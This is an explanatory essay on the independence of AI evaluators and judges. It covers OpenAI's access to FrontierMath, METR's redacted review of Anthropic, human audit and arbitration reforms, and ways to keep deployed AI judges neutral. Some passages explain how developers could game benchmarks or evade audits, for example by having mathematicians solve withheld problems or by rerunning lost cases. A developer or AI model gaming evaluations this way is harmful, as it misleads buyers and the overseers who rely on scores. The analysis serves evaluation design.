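OpenAI had access to a test used to grade its own model, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems called FrontierMath. The research group Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, with problems from more than 60 mathematicians. The following month, OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. OpenAI's role in funding the benchmark became public only around then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

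In January 2025, a former Epoch contractor posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the forum LessWrong. The contractor wrote that Epoch had not told contractors about the funding, and that most of them believed the problems and answers would stay fully private. The contractor had heard secondhand that OpenAI had access to both.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, except for 50 that Epoch was still finalizing, for which OpenAI would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

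Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal who had paid. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. It then disclosed the funding but not OpenAI's access or ownership. The contract did not prevent Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was the sponsor, and Epoch acknowledged that it should have told them more systematically. It promised to give future contributors this information before they take part and to disclose sponsorship and data access publicly.

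A buyer who compared o3 with a competitor's model in December 2024 could not have known that only one of the two companies had seen the solutions. None of this shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the solutions or that o3's score was wrong.

The 50 withheld solutions allow a partial check. If a model solves a much larger share of the problems whose answers OpenAI has seen, something is wrong. But the check can detect only large differences. If a model solves about half the problems, the gap between the 50 and the rest would have to be about 15 percentage points to be unlikely to arise by chance. OpenAI could also get around the check by having mathematicians solve the 50 problems, since it has the questions.

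Readers can now take the funding into account. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, notes that OpenAI funded the benchmark and that the benchmark also tests OpenAI's models.

### A simulated evaluator that sells access

Dave and colleagues simulated an AI market because no one can observe the same real market with and without an evaluator that depends on developers' fees. In the simulation, six fictional developers compete for customers over 40 monthly rounds, while an evaluator scores them on up to 13 benchmarks. In some runs the developers, investors and regulator follow fixed rules, and in others language models make their decisions.

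To simulate capture, Dave and colleagues made four changes:

1. Developers can submit several versions in each round and keep the best score. They pay a fee for each extra version out of their research budgets.
2. Developers that pay get early information about which skills a new benchmark rewards, which moves their estimates 70% of the way toward the correct answer.
3. Some developers get extra money for submissions from a parent company.
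4. The evaluator becomes a company, with income from submission fees and investors.

The main measure was the gap between a developer's published scores and how well its model satisfied customers with matching needs. Dave and colleagues ran the language-model version twice with the changes and twice without. The gap widened by 0.011 in one pair of runs and 0.008 in the other. Both increases are small on a scale where most of the developers' abilities start between 0.25 and 0.55.

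The simulation's design almost guaranteed the direction of this result. A published score is the best result so far, so extra attempts can raise it but never lower it, while satisfaction depends on the model's actual abilities. The effect on competition was less predictable. Dave and colleagues measured market concentration by adding up the squares of the developers' market shares, which gives 1 for a monopoly and about 0.17 for six equal companies. Concentration rose by 0.041 in 30 runs with fixed rules, which could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.20), and fell by an average of 0.029 with language models. Selling access might therefore help or hurt large developers.

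Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses because its numbers depend on assumptions they chose. They set the value of early information high enough for its effect to stand out from random variation, and they removed the usual delay in reporting scores to maximize the effect of extra submissions. The results come from two pairs of runs, which can show at most the direction of an effect. The researchers also cannot check the results against reality, because nobody can observe a model's true abilities or its customers' true satisfaction.

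The simulation illustrates how selling access could make scores less useful even if the grading is honest. The evaluator scores every submission by the same rules, but the developers gain from retries and early information.

### A critical review with most of the evidence removed

An evaluator can depend on a developer for access and still criticize it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then examined the claim from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

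METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup.

Anthropic also let METR read a private version of the August report, which was less certain than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2 but added that exceeding 2 overall "seems plausible". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that describing the result as about 2, rather than below 2, would have been more informative. The public wording was consistent with the company's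 best estimate, but it gave readers little idea how close that estimate was to 2.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was unwelcome for Anthropic, which had told the public that they had not.

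The finding about speed is a weaker test of METR's independence, because a company that sells AI may not mind hearing that its AI is powerful. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself warned in September that AI was increasingly building its successors.

Anthropic could not change METR's conclusions, but it had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. This is plausible because the evidence included details of how Anthropic trains its models. In return, METR had the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

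Such extensive redaction was unusual for METR. Earlier in 2026, it had assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which could also decide what non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* said that, apart from the exceptions it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

The redactions may have made METR's case look weaker than it was. Much of the remaining public evidence came from benchmark scores, which gave a speedup of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that it had seen stronger evidence it could not publish. Readers can't check whether that evidence supports METR's conclusion. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI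 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

### Control over verdicts and control over access

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic controlled which scores became public, who saw the test in advance, and how much of the evidence readers could examine. They did not control the verdicts themselves. Meta could not tell Arena voters how to vote, OpenAI could not stop Epoch from publishing a low score, and Anthropic could not rewrite METR's findings.

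The usual way to catch a biased judge is to give the same evidence to another one. This can work when a developer controls the first judge's verdict, because an independent judge may disagree, but it does not work when the developer controls which evidence the judges see. Two honest judges who see the same selected evidence will probably reach the same misleading conclusion, and their agreement will make it look more reliable.

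A developer that controls access can also control verdicts if evaluators soften their criticism to avoid losing that access. METR's experience is some evidence against this. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. Anthropic still gave METR extensive access that August, and METR criticized the company again. However, this case involves only one evaluator and one developer, and there is no record of what evaluators who were never invited would have found.

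METR could tell readers that important evidence was missing, because it had negotiated the right to do so. An AI judge usually sees only the file its deployer gives it and may be unable to tell what the deployer left out. Even if the judge noticed a gap, its warning would go to the deployer, which could decide whether to share it.

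## Does changing who appoints and pays a human evaluator work?

The best evidence that changing who appoints and pays an evaluator can work comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hire the auditors who measure their pollution. Researchers randomly picked about half of a group of factories and took that choice away from them, and their auditors' reports became much more honest. The evidence is weaker for other remedies that lawmakers and courts have tried, such as giving the choice to the opposing side, publishing arbitrators' records and banning one-sided appointments.

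### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid a private firm to visit three times a year, take air and water samples and report the results. A firm could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban firms that filed false reports. An audit of a typical textile plant should have cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 (roughly $480), so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

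Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories. They randomly chose 233 for the new system, which had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
2. A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it reported.
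3. Engineering colleges that did not compete for these audits rechecked 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also rechecked factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these factories met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the rechecks were over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. The table shows the share of readings within the legal limits for eight air and water pollutants.

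| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings within the limit | 85% | 67% |
| Rechecks within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new system removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when it audited a factory under the new system. The improvement therefore came from a change in how firms behaved, not from better auditors. Most of the evidence from arbitration, by contrast, concerns who is selected. However, when Duflo and colleagues used the rechecks to adjust for real differences in pollution, the difference within firms was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

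Factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than under the old system, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. The share of readings within the limits barely rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many remained over the limit. Honest reports put these factories at the greatest risk of punishment, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The size of the improvement is uncertain because part of it comes from a few very high readings at factories under the old system. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations.

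### Which part of the package worked?

The trial cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved alone, because Duflo and colleagues introduced all the parts together. They had too few factories to test each part separately, and they expected the parts to depend on each other. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would keep bringing in work even if someone rechecked the readings. Without rechecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still skip the sampling or accept a bribe.

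Two results give some idea of what individual parts of the reform did. When pay for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the earlier trend. This suggests that the bonus mattered, although other changes at those factories that year could have contributed. Rechecks also seemed to help under the old system, where the factory picked and paid the auditor. Auditors there reported more accurately if the colleges had recently rechecked another of their clients.

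Rechecks work well for pollution because a second team can measure the same chimney. A contract dispute has no physical quantity to measure, so a recheck would mean asking someone else to decide a sample of the same cases. The new system also cost nearly twice as much per audit and was paid for from a fund the researchers had raised. A permanent version would need funding that the factories could not withhold.

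### When bond issuers began to pay for ratings

Credit rating agencies provide evidence from a change in the opposite direction. Investors used to pay the agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) for its ratings of bonds. In July 1974 it began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978:

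effect = (S&P − Moody's after the switch) − (S&P − Moody's before it).

Using Moody's as the benchmark controls for changes in the economy that affected both agencies. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before the switch, and the difference disappeared afterward. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest in 1974 dollars. The ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern.

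However, higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate, because a company that pays an agency may also give it more private information. Later research on the same switch found that ratings paid for by issuers became relatively better at predicting defaults, so some of the increase may have corrected ratings that had been too low. The 1974 switch is good evidence that the source of payment affects verdicts, but weaker evidence that it makes them worse.

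After the 2008 financial crisis, American reforms restricted what credit rating agencies could do for issuers but still let issuers choose and pay them. Duflo and colleagues list two of these reforms. A 2008 agreement with New York's attorney general required issuers to pay upfront, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 limited the other services that agencies could sell to companies they rated. Paying upfront stops an issuer from withholding the fee after a bad rating, but the issuer can still hire a different agency next time.

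In 2010 the Senate voted for a system closer to Gujarat's, in which a board would assign agencies to rate certain complex securities. The final law instead required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to study the idea first. The SEC published its study in 2012 and did not set up such a board. Going back to having investors pay would be difficult too, because an investor can use a public rating without paying for it. Assignment would avoid that problem, but agencies would have less reason to compete on quality if their work no longer depended on their reputation.

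### When users choose and platforms pay

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets the weaker party, the user, choose who reviews a dispute with a social media platform. If the platform removes a user's post, or refuses to remove one they reported, the user can take the dispute to any certified body that covers it. The platform pays most of the cost. The bodies' decisions are not binding, but platforms must engage with them in good faith.

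This arrangement could bias dispute bodies toward users, because the platform pays regardless of who wins, but a body gets cases only if users choose it. Domain-name dispute providers likewise depend on trademark holders to choose them, and they rule for trademark holders most of the time.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest bodies, ruled against the platform in 88% of its 10,285 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). In 72% of all decisions, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. When it could review the content, users won 59% of the time.

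| Type of dispute | Cases reviewed | Users' win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Platform suspended an account | Under 150 | 35% |
| Platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Platform left reported content up | Over 2,100 | 63% |

The mix of cases explains much of what remains. Nearly half of the reviewed cases involved posts that someone had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up. Users won 70% of these cases and 48% of the others. Three campaign groups brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about posts left up. Such groups know the platforms' rules and can pick clear violations.

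There is no strong sign that Appeals Centre Europe favors users, but a win rate near 50% does not prove that it is neutral. People bring only the cases they think are worth the trouble, and nobody knows how many they should win. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally, but this is not a good comparison. Only a tiny fraction of disputes reach an outside body, and the people who persist may have stronger cases.

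A second body, User Rights, ruled against the platform in 72% of the cases in which it carried out a full legal review, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Two of the article's five authors work for User Rights, and the other three work for a company that sells content-moderation software. The difference of 13 percentage points between the two bodies could give users a reason to choose the one that rules against platforms more often, but it may reflect differences in the platforms and kinds of complaints each body handles. Researchers could test this by giving both bodies the same sample of disputes.

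Platforms no longer control who judges them, but they still control much of the evidence and decide whether to follow the ruling, so a user can choose a sympathetic judge and still gain little. Eder and colleagues report that TikTok handled nearly 90% of disputed content as User Rights recommended, compared with about 13% for Meta's platforms. Appeals Centre Europe sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions in the campaign groups' cases and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

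### Why do doctors win most surprise-billing disputes?

In the United States, the No Surprises Act protects patients from unexpected bills when a doctor or hospital outside their insurer's network treats them. The provider and the insurer settle the price between themselves. If they cannot agree, each names a price and a certified arbitrator must choose one of the two. The sides can agree on an arbitrator, and the government picks one if they don't. The loser pays the arbitrator's fee, which is fixed in advance, according to CMS's *List of certified independent dispute resolution entities*.

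Neither side can impose an arbitrator, yet the outcomes are lopsided. CMS's *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files* reports that doctors and hospitals won about 85% of 1.1 million decisions in the second half of 2025. Defaults don't explain this, as they do for much of the users' success in Europe:

| System | Side that files | Win rate, all decisions | Share decided by default | Win rate without defaults |
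|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe | Users | 88% | 72% | 59% |
| Surprise billing | Doctors and hospitals | 85% | 17% | 84% |

The way arbitrators must decide could explain part of the difference. A neutral arbitrator should choose the offer closer to the fair price. If the insurer offers I and the doctor asks for D, the doctor wins when

fair price > (I + D) ⁄ 2.

Suppose the insurer offers $100, the doctor asks for $300, and the arbitrator thinks the treatment is worth $210. The doctor wins because $300 is closer to $210, and receives the full $300 even though the arbitrator considers that much too high. An insurer that always makes low offers will lose often even if the arbitrators are fair. CMS found that insurers often based their offers on a benchmark meant to represent their median in-network rate, while doctors and hospitals based theirs on past payments.

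Low offers are a less convincing explanation for the largest awards. Hoadley, Watts and colleagues found in *The No Surprises Act IDR Process* that the median award to HaloMD, a company that files disputes for doctors, was 835% of the benchmark in the second quarter of 2025. If the insurer had offered the benchmark, a neutral arbitrator would have chosen 835% only if the treatment was worth more than about 470% of the benchmark. The treatment could be worth that much if the benchmark is far too low, as some doctors argue in court. Otherwise, the arbitrators are either favoring doctors or giving the benchmark very little weight.

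Some state systems produce more even results. Hoadley and colleagues report that doctors and hospitals won 45% of recent cases in Virginia's system, about 60% in Washington's and 66% in New Jersey's, though they won 81% in New York's. Anthem, an insurer that is suing several frequent filers, attributes Virginia's results to the state's additional rules and guidance. But Virginia's system handled only 252 cases in a year, while more than 34,000 cases from the state went to the federal system, and the two sets of cases may have little in common.

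The usual repeat-player explanation doesn't fit well here, because insurers are large and return constantly, so they should know the arbitrators as well as anyone. Doctors and hospitals have the advantage of deciding which cases arbitrators see, since they filed 99.9% of disputes in the first half of 2025. Arbitrators as a group also earn more when doctors keep filing, but any one arbitrator has only a weak reason to favor doctors, because an insurer can object to the doctor's choice of arbitrator and the next case may go to someone else.

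Until recently, nobody outside the system could test whether particular arbitrators leaned one way. According to CMS's *Independent dispute resolution reports* page, the late 2025 data are the first to name the arbitrator in each dispute. Researchers could now compare how different arbitrators decide similar claims by the same company. *Top Democrat investigates No Surprises arbiters* (Parduhn, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, wrote to six arbitrators in September 2026 to ask how they decide awards and how they are paid. Healthcare Dive cites an analysis that put total payouts in 2025 at almost $15 billion, more than six times what in-network care would have cost.

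### Do arbitrators decide better when their records are public?

Publishing arbitrators' records could help the weaker side choose an arbitrator better, without changing who makes the choice. California's disclosure law, which covers every consumer case from the previous five years, has clearly helped researchers such as Colvin and campaigners such as Public Citizen. No study appears to have tested whether California's arbitrators ruled differently once their records became public.

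*Does Information about Arbitrators' Win/Loss Ratios Improve Their Accuracy?* (Klement and Neeman, 2013) presents a model in which publishing these ratios can make arbitrators less accurate. Some arbitrators always rule for one side. The rest know the correct decision and want to make it, but they also want to be hired again. Each side can veto one candidate from a list of three.

An honest arbitrator may have a problem because a correct decision can look biased. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an arbitrator always rules for companies, and that companies deserve to win half of all cases. After one ruling for a company, the chance that the arbitrator is biased rises to

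0.2 ⁄ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 33%.

A ruling for the customer would have reduced it to zero. An arbitrator who wants more work therefore has a reason to rule for the customer even when the company is right.

Whether the arbitrator does so depends on the fee. Let a correct decision be worth 1 to the arbitrator and each fee be worth b. A second appointment is then worth 1 + b, because the arbitrator has no further career to protect and will decide that case correctly. If a wrong decision now raises the chance of a second appointment by g, the arbitrator will make it when

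g × (1 + b) > 1.

If the fee is worth the same as a correct decision (b = 1), the wrong decision must raise the chance of another appointment by more than 50 percentage points. If the fee is worth nine times as much, 10 points is enough.

When some arbitrators lean each way, letting both sides veto candidates improves accuracy in the model even if neither side knows anything about past decisions, because the vetoes remove the candidates most likely to be biased. Publishing arbitrators' records improves accuracy further if fees are small. If fees are large, arbitrators may rule against their suspected lean whatever the merits, and accuracy can fall. Their records then look balanced partly because some of their decisions are wrong, so an even win–loss record is poor evidence that an arbitrator is fair.

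Publishing arbitrators' records works worst when every arbitrator on the list might be biased in the same direction. This could happen if companies choose the arbitration provider and the provider drops anyone who often rules against them. An arbitrator with a record of ruling for customers is then clearly not biased toward companies, so the company can veto that person. In this version of the model, public records do not help select better arbitrators, and accuracy falls as fees rise.

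These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that nobody settles and that both sides use the records equally well. Egan and colleagues' estimates for brokerage arbitration suggest that customers would gain a lot from being as well informed as firms. But those estimates measure the size of awards, whereas Klement and Neeman studied how often decisions are correct. Information could raise awards to a fairer average while individual arbitrators still make some decisions to protect their records.

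Courts can also require arbitrators to disclose financial ties. In *Monster Energy v. City Beverages* (2019), a federal appeals court canceled an award that the drinks company Monster had won against a distributor. The arbitrator was a part-owner of JAMS, the company that administered the case, and had not told the parties. JAMS had handled 97 arbitrations for Monster in the previous five years. The court ruled that arbitrators must disclose any ownership stake in the company administering the case, and any nontrivial business that company does with a party.

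The distributor did not have to prove that the arbitrator had actually favored Monster, so the rule is useful against a bias that nobody could detect in a single award. But it covers an ownership stake in the provider, not the wish to be hired again, which every arbitrator may share. Disclosure also could not have helped the distributor choose another provider, because its contract with Monster already named JAMS. At most, the distributor could have objected to this arbitrator and asked for one who owned no part of JAMS.

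### Banning one-sided appointments

Indian courts have gone further by limiting who can appoint an arbitrator. In *Perkins Eastman v. HSCC* (2019), India's Supreme Court held that a person with an interest in a dispute cannot appoint its sole arbitrator. This matters especially for loans, because banks often wrote contracts that gave themselves that power. *Illusion Of Neutrality* (Mishra, 2026) describes how a two-judge bench of the Delhi High Court, in *Shikha Ghosh v. Axis Bank*, examined what it means for one party to appoint arbitrators unilaterally and repeatedly.

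A bank that appoints the arbitrator alone can choose someone likely to favor it (a selection effect), even if it never hires the same person twice. Repeated appointments could also lead an arbitrator to favor the bank in the hope of more work (a behavior effect), even if the borrower formally agreed to each one. India's arbitration law treats two or more appointments by the same party within three years as a possible reason to doubt an arbitrator's independence.

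A ban on one-sided appointments is easy to enforce because a court can read the contract without deciding whether the arbitrator was biased. But a bank can easily get around the ban by naming an outside institution to appoint the arbitrator, then moving its business elsewhere if it loses too often. The institution would then depend on the bank much as the arbitrator did. The ban also would not have helped brokerage customers, who already had an equal say in choosing the arbitrator.

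No study appears to have examined whether Indian borrowers do better when someone other than the bank appoints the arbitrator. Win rates would be a poor measure, because so many debt cases are uncontested. Researchers would learn more from contested cases, or from the amounts arbitrators award when both sides accept that the borrower owes something.

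## What would keep an AI judge independent of its deployer?

Most proposals for AI judges borrow from arbitration, which has long relied on approved lists, disclosure and the right to object to an arbitrator. A deployer can gain an advantage through its choice of model, what the model learns about the parties, the instructions and case file the model is given, or the model's training. A remedy for one of these often does nothing about the others. Hardly anyone has tried these remedies on AI judges that decide real disputes.

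### Taking the choice of model away from the deployer

The mildest reform is to let both sides agree on the model. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) comes close, since either party can decline its AI Arbitrator once a dispute has arisen. But an equal say does little for a party that doesn't know how the candidates differ. Brokerage customers could strike as many arbitrators as the firms could, and still got stingier ones. A company with thousands of disputes might test five models on old cases before agreeing to one, which a customer who has lost $60 will not do.

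The Kleros team's article for Wolters Kluwer suggests lists of approved models with known characteristics. A list helps if it excludes models with unusual leanings. In the earlier calculation, choosing the most favorable of five judges raised a company's win rate by 5.8 percentage points. If the company's win rates under the approved models had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 5, the increase would be only 2.3 points. However, the approved models could all produce similar win rates and still be too favorable to companies.

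Drawing the judge at random goes further. If the deployer has no influence over which judge is chosen, the selection effect is zero, however much the judges differ. If the pool also excludes models that the deployer trained, the deployer cannot tilt the result through training, though it still can through the instructions and the case file.

Whoever maintains the pool also has some power over the result. With the same spread of 5 points, removing the most customer-friendly of five judges would raise the company's average win rate by about 1.5 points, even if every draw were honest. The draw also has to happen only once, after the deployer has fixed its instructions, because a company that could draw again could keep drawing until it got the judge it wanted.

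The main drawback of assigning AI judges at random is that two customers with the same complaint could get different judges and different verdicts. Kleros draws human jurors at random, and the Gujarat trial assigned pollution auditors at random along with other reforms. Nobody appears to have done the same with AI judges in real disputes.

### Letting the other side see the judge and object to it

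The Kleros paper also calls for the record of each case to identify the model and its version, as it would identify a human arbitrator. But this would not reveal that the instructions put the burden of proof on the customer, or that the file included the company's earlier refusal. The customer would also need to see the model's settings, the full instructions, any scoring rubric and everything in the file. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government publication, proposes a similar minimum for people who test AI models: the purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the limits of the results and any conflicts of interest.

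With all this information, a losing party could give the same case to the same judge again, which is impossible with a human arbitrator. This could expose a company that secretly reruns the cases it loses. Suppose a model rules for the company half the time in a group of close disputes. If the company reruns each loss once and keeps any win, it will record a win rate of 75%. Outsiders who rerun the same disputes will find a rate of about 50%.

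Disclosure also has drawbacks. Once everyone knows how each model leans, companies can choose one that favors them. Publishing the judge's full instructions also helps parties tailor their arguments to it, and the parties with the most cases have the most reason to do this. Consumer groups or regulators could reduce the imbalance by testing the models themselves and publishing advice for customers.

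The Kleros paper proposes letting parties object when a model's known leaning raises a reasonable suspicion of imbalance, but it does not specify who could object or on what grounds. If each side could reject models without giving a reason, objections would work like the strikes in brokerage arbitration, which helped the firms more than their customers. Requiring evidence would prevent this, but the evidence would have to come from many disputes, and one customer rarely has access to that much. A consumer group would be better placed to object on behalf of everyone bound by the same contract.

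The AAA does not go this far, since its disclosure rules don't cover the software's leanings.

### Fixing the version in advance

A contract could name the exact version of the model that acts as judge. The company could then not switch to a newer version because it wins more often with that one, and an update could not change the outcome unnoticed. But the company may have chosen the named version because it was favorable, and the clause would then preserve that advantage for years.

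Developers also withdraw old models, sometimes before the contracts that name them end. If the contract allows "any successor", the customer risks a shift like the one between two versions of Claude in the Lemon disputes. If the company picks the replacement, it regains the choice the clause was supposed to remove.

A better clause would have a neutral body choose the replacement and compare it with the old version on a fixed set of past disputes. The comparison has to happen while the old version is still available. If the two versions disagree on 10% of disputes, the comparison needs about 2,000 disputes for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point shift in the company's win rate.

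An open-weight model avoids the problem of withdrawal because anyone can keep a copy. But the judge never improves, while companies often have years to use it and learn its weaknesses.

### Why a panel can keep the same lean

The Kleros paper suggests using panels of several AI models, perhaps even dozens, because AI judges are cheap. It also raises the question of whether large panels could cancel out individual biases so well that nobody would need a right to object. That depends on whether the judges' biases are independent of one another.

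Let σ² be the variance of the judges' leanings around their average, and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' leanings. The variance of the average of n judges combines n individual variances and n(n − 1) covariances:

variance = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] ⁄ n² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ) ⁄ n).

The table shows how much of a single judge's variance remains.

| Correlation between judges | 3 judges | 9 judges | Unlimited judges |
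|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 53% | 38% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 73% | 64% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 93% | 91% | 90% |

If the judges' leanings are independent, using nine judges removes most of the variance. If the leanings have a correlation of 0.6, 64% of the variance remains, and the nine judges are equivalent to only about one and a half independent ones.

Averaging does not shrink a lean that all the judges share, because the formula describes only their differences from the average.

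Majority voting can make a shared bias worse, because a larger panel more reliably reaches the result that each judge already favors. If a dispute is evenly balanced but each judge independently has a 60% chance of ruling for the company, the company wins 60% of the time with one judge, 65% with a majority vote of three and 73% with a majority vote of nine.

In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far the errors of 18 AI models from six families depend on each other, using questions with known answers. Two models will often fail the same hard question even if they are independent, so the method first estimates each model's chance of failing at a given level of difficulty. If two independent models each fail 10% of questions at some level, about 1% of the questions should be failed by both. If the overlap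 is 4%, the extra 3 percentage points suggest a shared weakness. The method gives more weight to easy questions, where a joint failure is more surprising. A second measure checks whether two models choose the same wrong answer more often than the popularity of that answer would explain.

Kuai and colleagues found statistically significant dependence between models. Judges whose errors resembled a model's errors were also more likely to endorse that model's answers too readily, with a correlation of about 0.5 on one set of questions and 0.45 on a set of mathematics problems. Giving less weight to judges that depended on each other or on the model under evaluation made the panel 3.5 percentage points more accurate than majority voting.

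This is useful for a developer's graders because it can show which are too similar to the model they grade. It is harder to apply to disputes, where the right answer is often unknown. Models that make the same mistakes in mathematics may not share a bias toward companies. Reweighting the judges also cannot remove a bias they all share.

A panel also doesn't stop the deployer from choosing the judges or from giving them all the same slanted instructions or incomplete file. Nine judges told to demand "clear proof" from the customer will probably all demand it.

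### Testing the judge by swapping the names

In an identity-swap test, an auditor gives a judge the same case twice, exchanging only the parties' names or roles. Suppose a building company, Acme, deploys an AI judge for its disputes with a supplier, Birch. Acme is the claimant in all 400 disputes in the audit. The auditor runs each dispute once with the real names and once with the names exchanged, so Birch appears to be making Acme's claim with Acme's evidence.

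| Result of the two runs | Disputes |
|---|---|
| The claimant wins both times | 172 |
| The respondent wins both times | 188 |
| Acme wins both times | 28 |
| Birch wins both times | 12 |

Swapping the companies' names made no difference in 360 of the 400 disputes. In the other 40, the same company won whichever side it was on. Acme won 28 of these and Birch won 12. If the swaps had changed the verdicts at random, each company should have won about 20. A split at least this uneven would happen by chance about 2% of the time, so there is fairly good evidence that the judge favors Acme's name.

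With the real names, the claimant wins 172 + 28 = 200 disputes, or 50%. With the names exchanged, the claimant wins 172 + 12 = 184, or 46%. Having Acme's name instead of Birch's therefore raises the claimant's win rate by 4 percentage points.

Acme won exactly half of the real disputes, but that is weak evidence that the judge was fair unless someone knows how many cases each side should have won. A biased judge might let a company win 50% of its cases when it deserved to win 30%.

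Passing the test doesn't prove fairness either, because the test detects only a response to the parties' identities, which is one form of behavior effect. Claude Opus 4.8 ruled for Lemon more often because it placed a heavier burden on whoever brought the claim. A judge like that could treat every name identically and pass. A judge with instructions that favor respondents could also pass, even though those instructions would help a deployer that is usually the respondent.

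Swapping the parties' names is also harder when the dispute is between a customer and a company. The company has login records and a legal department, while the customer has a few emails, so the swap can create an absurd case. An auditor could instead keep the names as they are and change only the sentence that says who hired the judge.

Hiding the parties' identities should prevent the judge from favoring a name, if the hiding works. The experiments by Betley and colleagues are encouraging because their AI agents stopped favoring particular labels when the instructions kept them from opening the column that held those labels. Contracts are harder to disguise because product names and standard clauses may reveal the company. The judge also needs some facts about the parties, such as whether one is a consumer if the law gives consumers extra protection.

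An outside auditor should mix test cases with real ones without warning, just as the engineering colleges in Gujarat gave no warning of their rechecks. Otherwise, a deployer could use one set of instructions for the audit and another for its customers. Researchers have swapped labels in experiments, but no one appears to have published an audit of this kind on an AI judge that decides real disputes.

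### California's ban on delegating decisions to AI

Under California's SB 574, arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026). They also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment. The bill, by Senator Thomas Umberg, passed the Assembly 75–0 and the Senate 39–0 on August 31, 2026. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, and it should take effect on January 1, 2027.

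An earlier version of the bill, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's January analysis, *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), also banned arbitrators from delegating any task to AI if this "could influence procedural or substantive decisions". It made them responsible for every aspect of an award. The final law contains neither provision.

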